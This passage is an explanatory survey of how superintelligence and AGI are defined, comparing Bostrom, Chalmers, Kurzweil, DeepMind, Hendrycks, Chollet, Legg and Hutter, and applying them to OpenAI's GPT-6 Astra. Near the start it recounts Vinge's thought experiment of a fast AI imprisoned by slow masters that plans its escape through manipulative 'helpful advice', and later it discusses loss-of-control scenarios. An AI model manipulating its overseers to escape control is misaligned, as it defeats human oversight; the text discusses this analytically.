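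Even weak superintelligence would be very powerful. The FAQ's example is an uploaded person who thinks a thousand times faster than a brain and could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Vinge argued that this kind of intellect would be hard to imprison. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each time the masters spent half a minute considering a request, the prisoner would have about a year to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

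Vinge illustrated the limits of speed by imagining a dog's mind run very fast. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. Likewise, a strong superintelligence might grasp things that a human mind could never grasp at any speed. Vinge thought that most speculation was about weak superintelligence, but that the strong kind was a better guide to life after the Singularity.

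Bostrom admitted in the FAQ that the distinction may not be clear-cut. A person could in principle work out by hand anything a computer can work out by following rules, given a long enough life, enough scrap paper and no mistakes. So if a strong superintelligence is a computer program, a person could follow the program and get the same answers. But this is almost exactly what the man does in Searle's Chinese room, and like him, that person might produce a brilliant theory without understanding it. Weak and strong superintelligence might therefore give the same answers in the end, but the strong kind could still have insights that the weak kind lacks.

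In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. This is the FAQ's weak superintelligence.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general fields, is vastly better than that of any existing system.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This is the FAQ's strong superintelligence.

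The collective form was a change from Bostrom's earlier position. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) said that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that they are much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

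*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, notes that the retailer Target can stop a shoplifter as quickly as a person can stop someone from taking their chewing gum, but that Target does no new thinking when this happens. It may have been much smarter than any individual when it worked out its procedures and hired people to follow them, but that could have taken months or years. Existing organisations also fall short of collective superintelligence by the 2014 definition, which requires performance far better than anything we have now.

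Such a group might be easier to form with machines than with people. In his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom points out that artificial intellects are easy to copy, and that each copy can start with all the knowledge its predecessors have gathered. A company has to train every new employee, but it could train one artificial intellect and run copies of it on as many computers as it had.

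### How far above human?

Bostrom changed his wording several times. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a superintelligence is "much smarter" than the best human brains; in the FAQ, it "radically" outperforms them; and in his 2014 book, it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction, requires only that a mind be "much more intelligent than any human". All these definitions require a large margin, but none specifies how large. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the result of an intelligence explosion as systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", which is a much higher standard than surpassing any one person.

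Chalmers's *The Singularity* uses three terms for levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means artificial intelligence of human level or greater, and "AI+" means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. Separate terms let a critic accept the first step and reject the third, which is hard to do when one word covers everything above human level. But we have no scale for measuring the distance from a mouse to a person, so the boundary of AI++ is vague.

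Kurzweil's figure for 2045, a billion times all human intelligence in 2005, looks much more exact. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he based it on computing power. He assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10²⁶. He expected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much computing power and people would be spending about $1 trillion a year on computing. That spending would buy a billion times the computing power of those ten billion brains.

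Estimates of the brain's computing power varied widely. In the FAQ, Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The lower figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain. The higher figure comes from multiplying the number of neurons by the number of connections per neuron, the firing rate, and the number of instructions needed to represent each signal. Bostrom treated software as a separate problem, and thought it was harder to predict when it would be solved. Kurzweil's figure measures hardware, so a billionfold increase in computing power would not necessarily make a machine a billion times as capable.

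One way to compare the definitions is to consider a system that is slightly better than the best human expert at every cognitive task. It is a little better than the best doctor at diagnosing illnesses, the best mathematician at proving theorems, and the best diplomat at negotiating. The top level of Google DeepMind's scale of AGI is "artificial superintelligence".

| Standard | What it requires | Does the system qualify? |
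|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field | Probably not |
| Chalmers's AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human | Yes |
| Chalmers's AI++ | As far above that human as that human is above a mouse | No |
| DeepMind's top level | Outperforms all humans at a wide range of tasks | Yes |
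| Kurzweil's figure for 2045 | A billion times all human intelligence in 2005 | No |

The answer for Bostrom is only "probably not" because the system would be far more capable overall than any single person. The best mathematician, for example, is usually not also a great diplomat. If "humans" in the 2014 definition means individual people, the system arguably qualifies. But Bostrom's earlier definitions compare a superintelligence with the best human brains in each field, and the system is only slightly better than those.

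Kurzweil's figure is a total for all the computing created in a year, not a definition of superintelligence, so no single machine has to reach it. If our system ran on hardware equal to one brain, that total would be ten billion billion times its computing power. Running the system on less efficient hardware would bring it closer to Kurzweil's figure without making it any better at diagnosis or mathematics.

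DeepMind could correctly announce "artificial superintelligence" by its own standard, and a reader of Bostrom or Chalmers might imagine something enormously more powerful. But even a system with a small advantage over humans might be a cause for concern. It would be slightly better than the best human at designing AI, and its owner could run a million copies of it. If the copies worked well together, they might amount to a collective superintelligence, although no single copy was superintelligent. Good's intelligence explosion, if it is possible at all, could therefore start with a machine that isn't yet ultraintelligent.

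### Is the word too broad?

The writer Matthew Barnett objects that "superintelligence" covers too wide a range of abilities to be useful in reasoning. His examples range from a hypothetical "GPT-8", a chatbot model a few generations more advanced than those of the time, to a "Jupiter brain", an AI with the computing power of a gas giant. A claim about what "a superintelligence" can do may be true of the Jupiter brain but false of GPT-8, and people often don't say which they mean. Barnett would like more precise terms, though he doubts that everyone would adopt them.

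One person who replied to Barnett defended using such words in a deliberately vague way. They argued that we don't yet understand minds well enough to be precise, and that a precise definition may pick out the wrong thing and hide what we are still confused about. This is a good reason not to pretend we can measure the distance from a mouse to a person, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular claim applies to GPT-8. We can say which part of the range we mean without a theory of minds.

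A better reply is that a broad word does no harm in an argument that works for everything the word covers. "Mammal" covers both mice and whales, but we can still say that mammals need oxygen. Vinge's argument about the prisoner works in a similar way. If thinking very fast is enough to escape, an intellect that is both faster and smarter should be able to escape too, however much smarter it is.

The reply doesn't help with arguments that need a machine near the top of the range. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence could work out how to stop ageing in a week. This might be true of a Jupiter brain, but that gives us little reason to expect it of a machine that only just qualifies as superintelligent. Barnett's objection applies here, so the speaker would have to say how powerful a machine they mean.

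## Why can one system count as AGI under one definition and not under another?

One system can count as AGI under one definition and not another because the definitions measure different things. Some measure how well a system performs across many tasks, others how much paid work it could do or how efficiently it learns. Even definitions that measure the same thing can set different thresholds.

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Whether they were right depends on what they meant by AGI, and according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test. The society, which belongs to the AGI research community, therefore compared Astra with many of the tests that researchers had proposed.

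### Breadth and level of performance

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that rates a system by its performance and its generality. Performance is how well the system does compared with people. Generality is how wide its range is, and the scheme has only two settings for this, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the levels of performance:

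| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | About that of an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people in the comparison group. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, counts as virtuoso but narrow. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, as expert but narrow in its version of the scheme. ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 count as "Emerging AGI" because they could do many things, but often no better than an unskilled person.

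So on DeepMind's scale, some systems were already a kind of AGI in 2023. Microsoft researchers made a similar claim that year, when they reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. But someone who heard only that ChatGPT was "AGI" would probably imagine a system at one of the higher levels, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that no general system had reached even the "Competent" level.

A general system has to meet a level's threshold on most tasks to reach that level, so its level can depend on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose we test a system on 100 tasks. It reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 55 of them and at least the 50th percentile on 80, and it matches an unskilled person on the other 20. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI. If it means at least three quarters, the system is only Competent, and if it means at least nine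 tenths, the system is Emerging. Aguilera Briones similarly concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

Classifying systems only as narrow or general is also a problem. A system that can write and program but can't understand pictures is neither as narrow as AlphaGo nor as general as a person. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. At the fourth level, for example, a system can work successfully in most areas where people use their minds.

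### Paid work

Nilsson's employment test measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of paid human work that machines could do. OpenAI's founding Charter also uses work as its standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

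A system can meet one of these standards and not another. Machines that did every job as well as the average worker would score 100% on Nilsson's test, but they wouldn't meet the Charter's definition, because they wouldn't outperform the average worker. The Charter also requires autonomy, meaning that a system can work without a person directing every step. DeepMind's scheme grades autonomy separately, so a system that gave expert answers to every question but never did anything without an instruction could be Expert AGI under that scheme but not AGI under OpenAI's Charter.

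"Most economically valuable work" could mean most of the hours people work or most of the wages they earn. Suppose office work takes up 40% of a country's working hours but earns 60% of its wages. A system that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would be AGI if we counted wages, but not if we counted hours.

We would also have to decide which year's work to count. Companies once employed people to do arithmetic all day, and nobody pays for that now. If we count only the work that people still do, every job that machines take over drops out of the total, so machines could take over one job after another without getting any closer to a majority. Fixing the list of jobs in advance, say as it stood in 2020, would solve this, but the test would then leave out any new jobs that people had moved into, which might be the hardest to automate.

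Neither standard clearly requires a single system to do all the work. Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn many jobs, but the share of work that machines can do would also rise if engineers built a separate machine for each job. The Charter uses the plural "systems". A thousand narrow programs might therefore together pass a test based on paid work, even though none of them would be general.

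### A human cognitive profile

A company could also ask whether a system has the mental abilities of a person, whatever jobs it can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten groups, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many mental tests are related. Each group is worth 10 points, and a system is AGI under this definition if it scores 100.

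| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
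| Long-term memory storage | Continually learning new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

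GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total but scored zero for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering the gist of a story and following a user's preferences over time without a reminder. A system with full marks for everything else would score 90 points and still not be AGI.

GPT-5's total of 57% depends on giving every ability the same weight, so it doesn't mean GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI in any deeper sense. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted double, GPT-5 would score about 66% and GPT-4 about 35%. But the weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks on all ten abilities.

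Hendrycks and colleagues describe their standard as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They compare a system with a well-educated adult, who can't perform surgery or rewire a house without training, so a system could score 100 and be unable to do most paid work. The tests also leave out motor skills and touch, which nurses and plumbers need. A system that never remembered anything new would score below 100, but it might still outperform people in most jobs if its owner gave it good notes every morning.

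Google DeepMind has proposed a similar profile. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
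- social cognition, or understanding and responding to other people

Burnell and colleagues would test people and machines on the same tasks, then work out what percentage of the people a machine outperforms on each faculty. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they treat social cognition as a faculty of its own and measure speed separately, partly because speed also depends on hardware. A slow but otherwise excellent system could therefore have a perfect profile under their method but score below 100 under that of Hendrycks and colleagues.

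Burnell and colleagues don't set a pass mark for AGI. They say a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Nobody could apply their method fully when they proposed it, because there were too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests were public, so a system's training data might have included the answers.

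### Learning new skills

A system can perform a task well because it learns quickly or because it has practiced a great deal. If two programs play a new card game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they would get the same score on a test of skill, but the first would probably do much better at another new game.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills. Bennett (2025) explains in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* that a system is AGI by this standard if it can generalise and learn new skills at least as well as a human. A system could fail this test but pass one based on paid work. If its makers had trained it separately on millions of examples of every common job, it could replace most workers and still be slow to learn a job that nobody had done before.

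Chollet created a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure this ability. In ARC-AGI-3, the system enters a simple world, like a video game, that it has never seen before and gets no instructions. It has to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve essentially all of these worlds.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one "harness", the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra lost its reasoning after each move. A "provider adapter" let it keep that reasoning. Business Standard notes that the model was the same in both runs.

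Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because all the models take the test under the same conditions. The higher one is arguably a fairer comparison with people, because human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. It also took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

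This is strong evidence that Astra can learn some new things efficiently. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, warned that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. The worlds in ARC-AGI-3 are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal. A person starting a new job has to cope with colleagues who change their minds, and may have to work out which goals are worth pursuing.

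Researchers also disagree about which resources, if any, should count when judging intelligence. Pei Wang, who contributed to the book that popularised "AGI", defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Bennett counts both the data and the energy a system needs, and would call it AGI if it adapted at least as generally as a human scientist. Legg and Hutter object that we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent than the person. So a machine that learned from very few examples but used as much electricity as a city could be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but much less so by Bennett's.

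### Reward in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that didn't depend on human abilities. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed many existing definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person or a program, and an environment is anything it can interact with, such as a game.

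At each turn, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well things are going. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy.

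Legg and Hutter combined an agent's results in all such environments into a single score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the score we want to find.
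- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. It lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
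- $\Sigma$ (sigma) means that we multiply the expected reward in each environment by its weight and then add up the results.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. If an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, we expect 10 next. A complicated formula also fits these four numbers and predicts 58, but that would seem an odd answer. With more weight on simple environments, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

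The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score by this measure. It plays chess extremely well, but chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has little weight. Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. A very basic program that kept a table of which actions had brought rewards would score higher, because it would learn a little in a great many environments.

The weights can decide which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose that there are only three environments and two agents, A and B. A is perfect in the first environment and useless in the others, while B does fairly well in all three:

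| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| B's expected reward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| Weights if the programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Weights if each program is 2 bits long | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and B scores 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent. For the same two agents, equal weights give A 0.25 and B 0.45, so B is more intelligent.

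The weights are not completely fixed because the length of a program depends on the language we write it in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. If we switch to another machine, we can add a translator to the start of each program, so no environment's complexity can rise by more than the length of the translator. This limits how much the weights can change, but in our example a one-bit change in the complexity of two of the environments reversed the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

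However, Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can come as close as we like to the highest possible score if we choose the reference machine to suit it. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that treats the agent normally as long as it follows its usual behaviour, but permanently stops rewarding any agent that behaves differently. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify the natural ones.

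Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out $K(\mu)$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing an agent in a random sample of environments, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the ones at or below 100. An agent could therefore fail in nearly every complex environment and still score well.

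The formula also gives a score without a pass mark. To use it as a definition of AGI, we could require a system to score at least as high as a person, but Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for dealing with human senses, and they thought people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

### Are humans general intelligences?

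If human brains are specialised, a machine could match people at everything and still not be fully general. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI risk, thinks this is a reason to stop treating "human-level AI" and "AGI" as the same thing. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He argues that humans are not general, because some machines can learn things that no unaided human can.

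His examples include working out a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. Narrow AI systems can already do these things. He also borrows a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The human brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. The order wouldn't affect a learning system that didn't rely on this.

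These examples show that people are less general than they might think. We tend not to notice the problems we can't attempt, and we design intelligence tests around the ones we can. But the conclusion that humans are not "general intelligences" depends on Yampolskiy's demanding definition. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, agrees that people cope badly with most conceivable tasks, but he still uses "generality" for the human kind of breadth and treats general intelligence as a matter of degree.

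It is also unclear whether anything could be general in Yampolskiy's sense. Leike and Hutter describe environments in which an agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none. If one such environment rewards turning left and another rewards turning right, no agent can succeed in both, because it has to act before it can find out which one it is in. Yampolskiy could reply that success in these environments depends on luck rather than learning, and that he means only what an agent could learn efficiently. He would then have to explain which tasks count as learnable, which is not much easier than explaining which count as human tasks.

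Yampolskiy concludes that AGI, as he defines it, is the same as superintelligence. He adds that this settles, "from definitions", the debate about how quickly AI would advance from AGI to superintelligence, since there would be no gap between them. But the choice of definition doesn't affect how fast machines improve, so someone who expects fifty years to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence can accept Yampolskiy's terms and say that AGI will arrive fifty years after human-level AI.

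### What "human-level" leaves open

Most other definitions compare machines with people, and the comparison can hide several choices. Yampolskiy imagines a company announcing a human-level AI. When we ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, it fails at both, and the company explains that most people would fail too.

Whether a system counts as AGI depends first of all on which people we compare it with. Two proposals from Google DeepMind use percentiles, but Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Suppose that a program is at the 20th percentile of professional translators of Japanese. In a representative sample of British adults, few of whom know any Japanese, it might be above the 95th.

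The choice of tasks matters just as much. A system with no body might do very well on the tests used by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leave out physical skills. It would do worse on a list of all paid jobs, and worse still if the list also included dancing and changing nappies.

People also rarely specify how reliable a system has to be. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can give very different results when it attempts the same task several times. If a system has an even chance of success on each of five independent attempts, it will succeed at least once 97% of the time, but it will succeed in all five only 3% of the time. The 97% figure would be relevant to a mathematician who can check each proof and throw away the bad ones, while an airline choosing a system to land its planes would need to know the 3% figure.

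Finally, we need to decide which tools the machine and the people it is compared with can use. A person with a calculator can multiply 317 by 913, and a system that can search the internet can answer a history question without remembering the answer. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a machine together with its built-in tools, since companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They think the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

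### Does GPT-6 Astra count as AGI?

At the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said that people would look back and ask when AGI had arrived, and that "I think it might be about this model." In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials, and that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Huang was less cautious, and posted on 6 September that AGI had arrived. His post was also good publicity for his own company, since it mentioned that Astra had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia units.

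Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, replied the same day. He complained that announcing AGI without explaining what it means muddies the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. He also argued that Astra fell short of the conventional definitions. He saw important progress in areas such as programming, but no evidence that Astra had the same ability in every area.

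Marcus had in mind a test that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed earlier. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would treat success in at least eight as strong evidence that a system was general. Marcus estimated, without a trial, that Astra might manage one or two. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a different test and pass mark, so even a single critic may use more than one standard.

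In its comparison, published on 10 September, the AGI Society found evidence that Astra had several of the abilities researchers have linked to general intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on some of the others. For the imitation game, Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It concluded that there was no generally accepted test for AGI.

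The following table applies the main definitions to Astra, including the broad one from ISO/IEC.

| Definition or test | What it requires | Evidence about Astra | Does Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks | Useful results in programming, science, office work and computer use | Probably |
| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | About the level of an unskilled human on most tasks | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Yes |
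| DeepMind's Competent AGI | At least the median of skilled adults on most tasks | Most published scores are not percentiles of skilled adults | Not established |
| OpenAI Charter | Outperforms humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | 59.3% on a test of office tasks and 41.4% on one of longer workflows | Not established |
| Nilsson's employment test | Measures the share of paid work that machines can do | A few sample tasks don't give a share of all work | No pass mark |
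| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten mental abilities | They scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Unknown |
| Chollet | Learns new skills at least as well as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Perhaps, but shown only in closed worlds |
| Legg and Hutter | Measures reward across all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score | No pass mark |
| Marcus and Brundage | At least eight of ten varied tasks | One or two, by Marcus's estimate | No, if Marcus is right |
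| Yampolskiy | Can learn anything that any other agent can learn | It would have to match every specialised system at its own task | Almost certainly not |

Brockman and Huang could therefore defend their claim by choosing a modest definition. "AGI has arrived" is true if AGI means Emerging AGI, but in that sense it had already been true for more than three years. For the claim to be both true and important, they would need a more demanding standard that Astra met and earlier models didn't. The ARC-AGI-3 results make learning new skills the most promising candidate.

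More surprisingly, the evidence that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition is weak. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This is progress towards the autonomy that the Charter requires. But we can't tell from these scores whether Astra did the tasks better than the people who normally do them, and tests on a computer can't cover work such as nursing or plumbing.

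We also have to be careful about which system did what. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, which other mathematicians still had to check, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence for Brockman's claim than it might seem. The Charter's definition refers to "systems", so someone could perhaps count the achievements of all OpenAI's models together. The test from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't allow this, because one system has to have all ten abilities itself.

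## What happened when researchers and transhumanists argued in these words?

Researchers, transhumanists and writers on AI risk often meant different things by the word they were arguing about, but this rarely explained their whole disagreement. Five exchanges between 2006 and 2026 show this when we apply Chalmers's method of elimination, which involves restating a dispute without the disputed word and checking whether any disagreement remains. The remaining disagreement was usually about how soon machines would improve, how far present methods would take them, or how early people should prepare.

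### One name for two projects

According to web3.lu (2013), a technology website, Goertzel, Pei Wang, Phil Goetz and Bruce Klein organised the first AGI workshop in May 2006 to bridge the gap between narrow and general-purpose AI. They worked through the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2001 to foster powerful and "ethically positive" AGI. The institute held the first full conference in Memphis in March 2008, in association with the AAAI. The AGI Society, which Goertzel, Wang and others founded in 2011, later took over the annual conferences.

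The meetings gave engineers and futurists a common venue and name. web3.lu describes the goal as general-purpose systems comparable to the human mind, "and perhaps ultimately well beyond" it. An engineer could treat going beyond the human mind as a remote possibility and design a program that learns, while a transhumanist might attend mainly because of that possibility.

Suppose an engineer and a futurist at one of these conferences both say that AGI is worth pursuing. Without the word "AGI", the engineer might say that researchers should build programs that can learn to solve kinds of problems nobody prepared them for. The futurist might say that people should build machines that will surpass them and change what it is to be human. These claims don't conflict, so the test reveals no dispute. But they agree on less than they seemed to, because the engineer has said nothing about what should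 happen after the program works.

Because engineers and futurists used the same name, criticism of the futurists could also fall on the engineers. In 2007, Goertzel published a response to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and to a critique of Kurzweil by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, quote his remark that the vast majority of AI researchers "remain deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. A researcher could doubt Kurzweil's date of 2045 and still want machines with broad abilities, as McCarthy and Nilsson did. But someone who had met "AGI" mainly in discussions of the Singularity might reject both ideas. Goertzel was giving his own impression of his opponents, so his remark is better evidence that AGI researchers felt isolated than of exactly what other researchers rejected.

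### The AAAI panel on long-term futures

The AAAI helped organise an AGI conference in the same year that its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's terms of reference, which the AAAI published, included the prospect that computers would reach "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions". This wording leaves open whether one machine would have to reach human level at everything.

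AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Margaret Boden and Oren Etzioni, but not Kurzweil, Vinge or Goertzel. The participants met at Asilomar in California in February 2009, after several months of discussion by email and phone. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, but Horvitz and Selman (2009) stressed in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the situations were very different. The biologists had only recently learned to modify genes and had paused some of their research, whereas AI had made steady progress that AI researchers found somewhat disappointing.

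Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were and explain why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report didn't give that explanation, so a reader who took the risks seriously had no argument to respond to.

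It is also hard to tell exactly what the panel doubted. Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion as a time when computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves, but for Good this was only the step before the explosion. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a later defence of Good's idea from the transhumanist think tank IEET, took his main point to be about the start of the process, when a machine would probably become far more intelligent than people soon after reaching human level. On this reading, Good said less about how fast or how far the later stages would go.

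If we bar "intelligence explosion" and "singularity", at least four claims remain:

1. Computers will one day design computers more intelligent than themselves.
2. Machines will then advance from human level to far above it in a short time.
3. This will happen within a few decades.
4. People will lose control of the machines.

A panellist who rejected only the third claim would have been sceptical about a "coming" singularity but could have accepted Good's whole argument, while one who rejected the first would have disagreed with Good directly. Some panellists evidently saw the difficulty, because they recommended more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. The panel also wanted better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, which many people worried about superintelligence would have welcomed.

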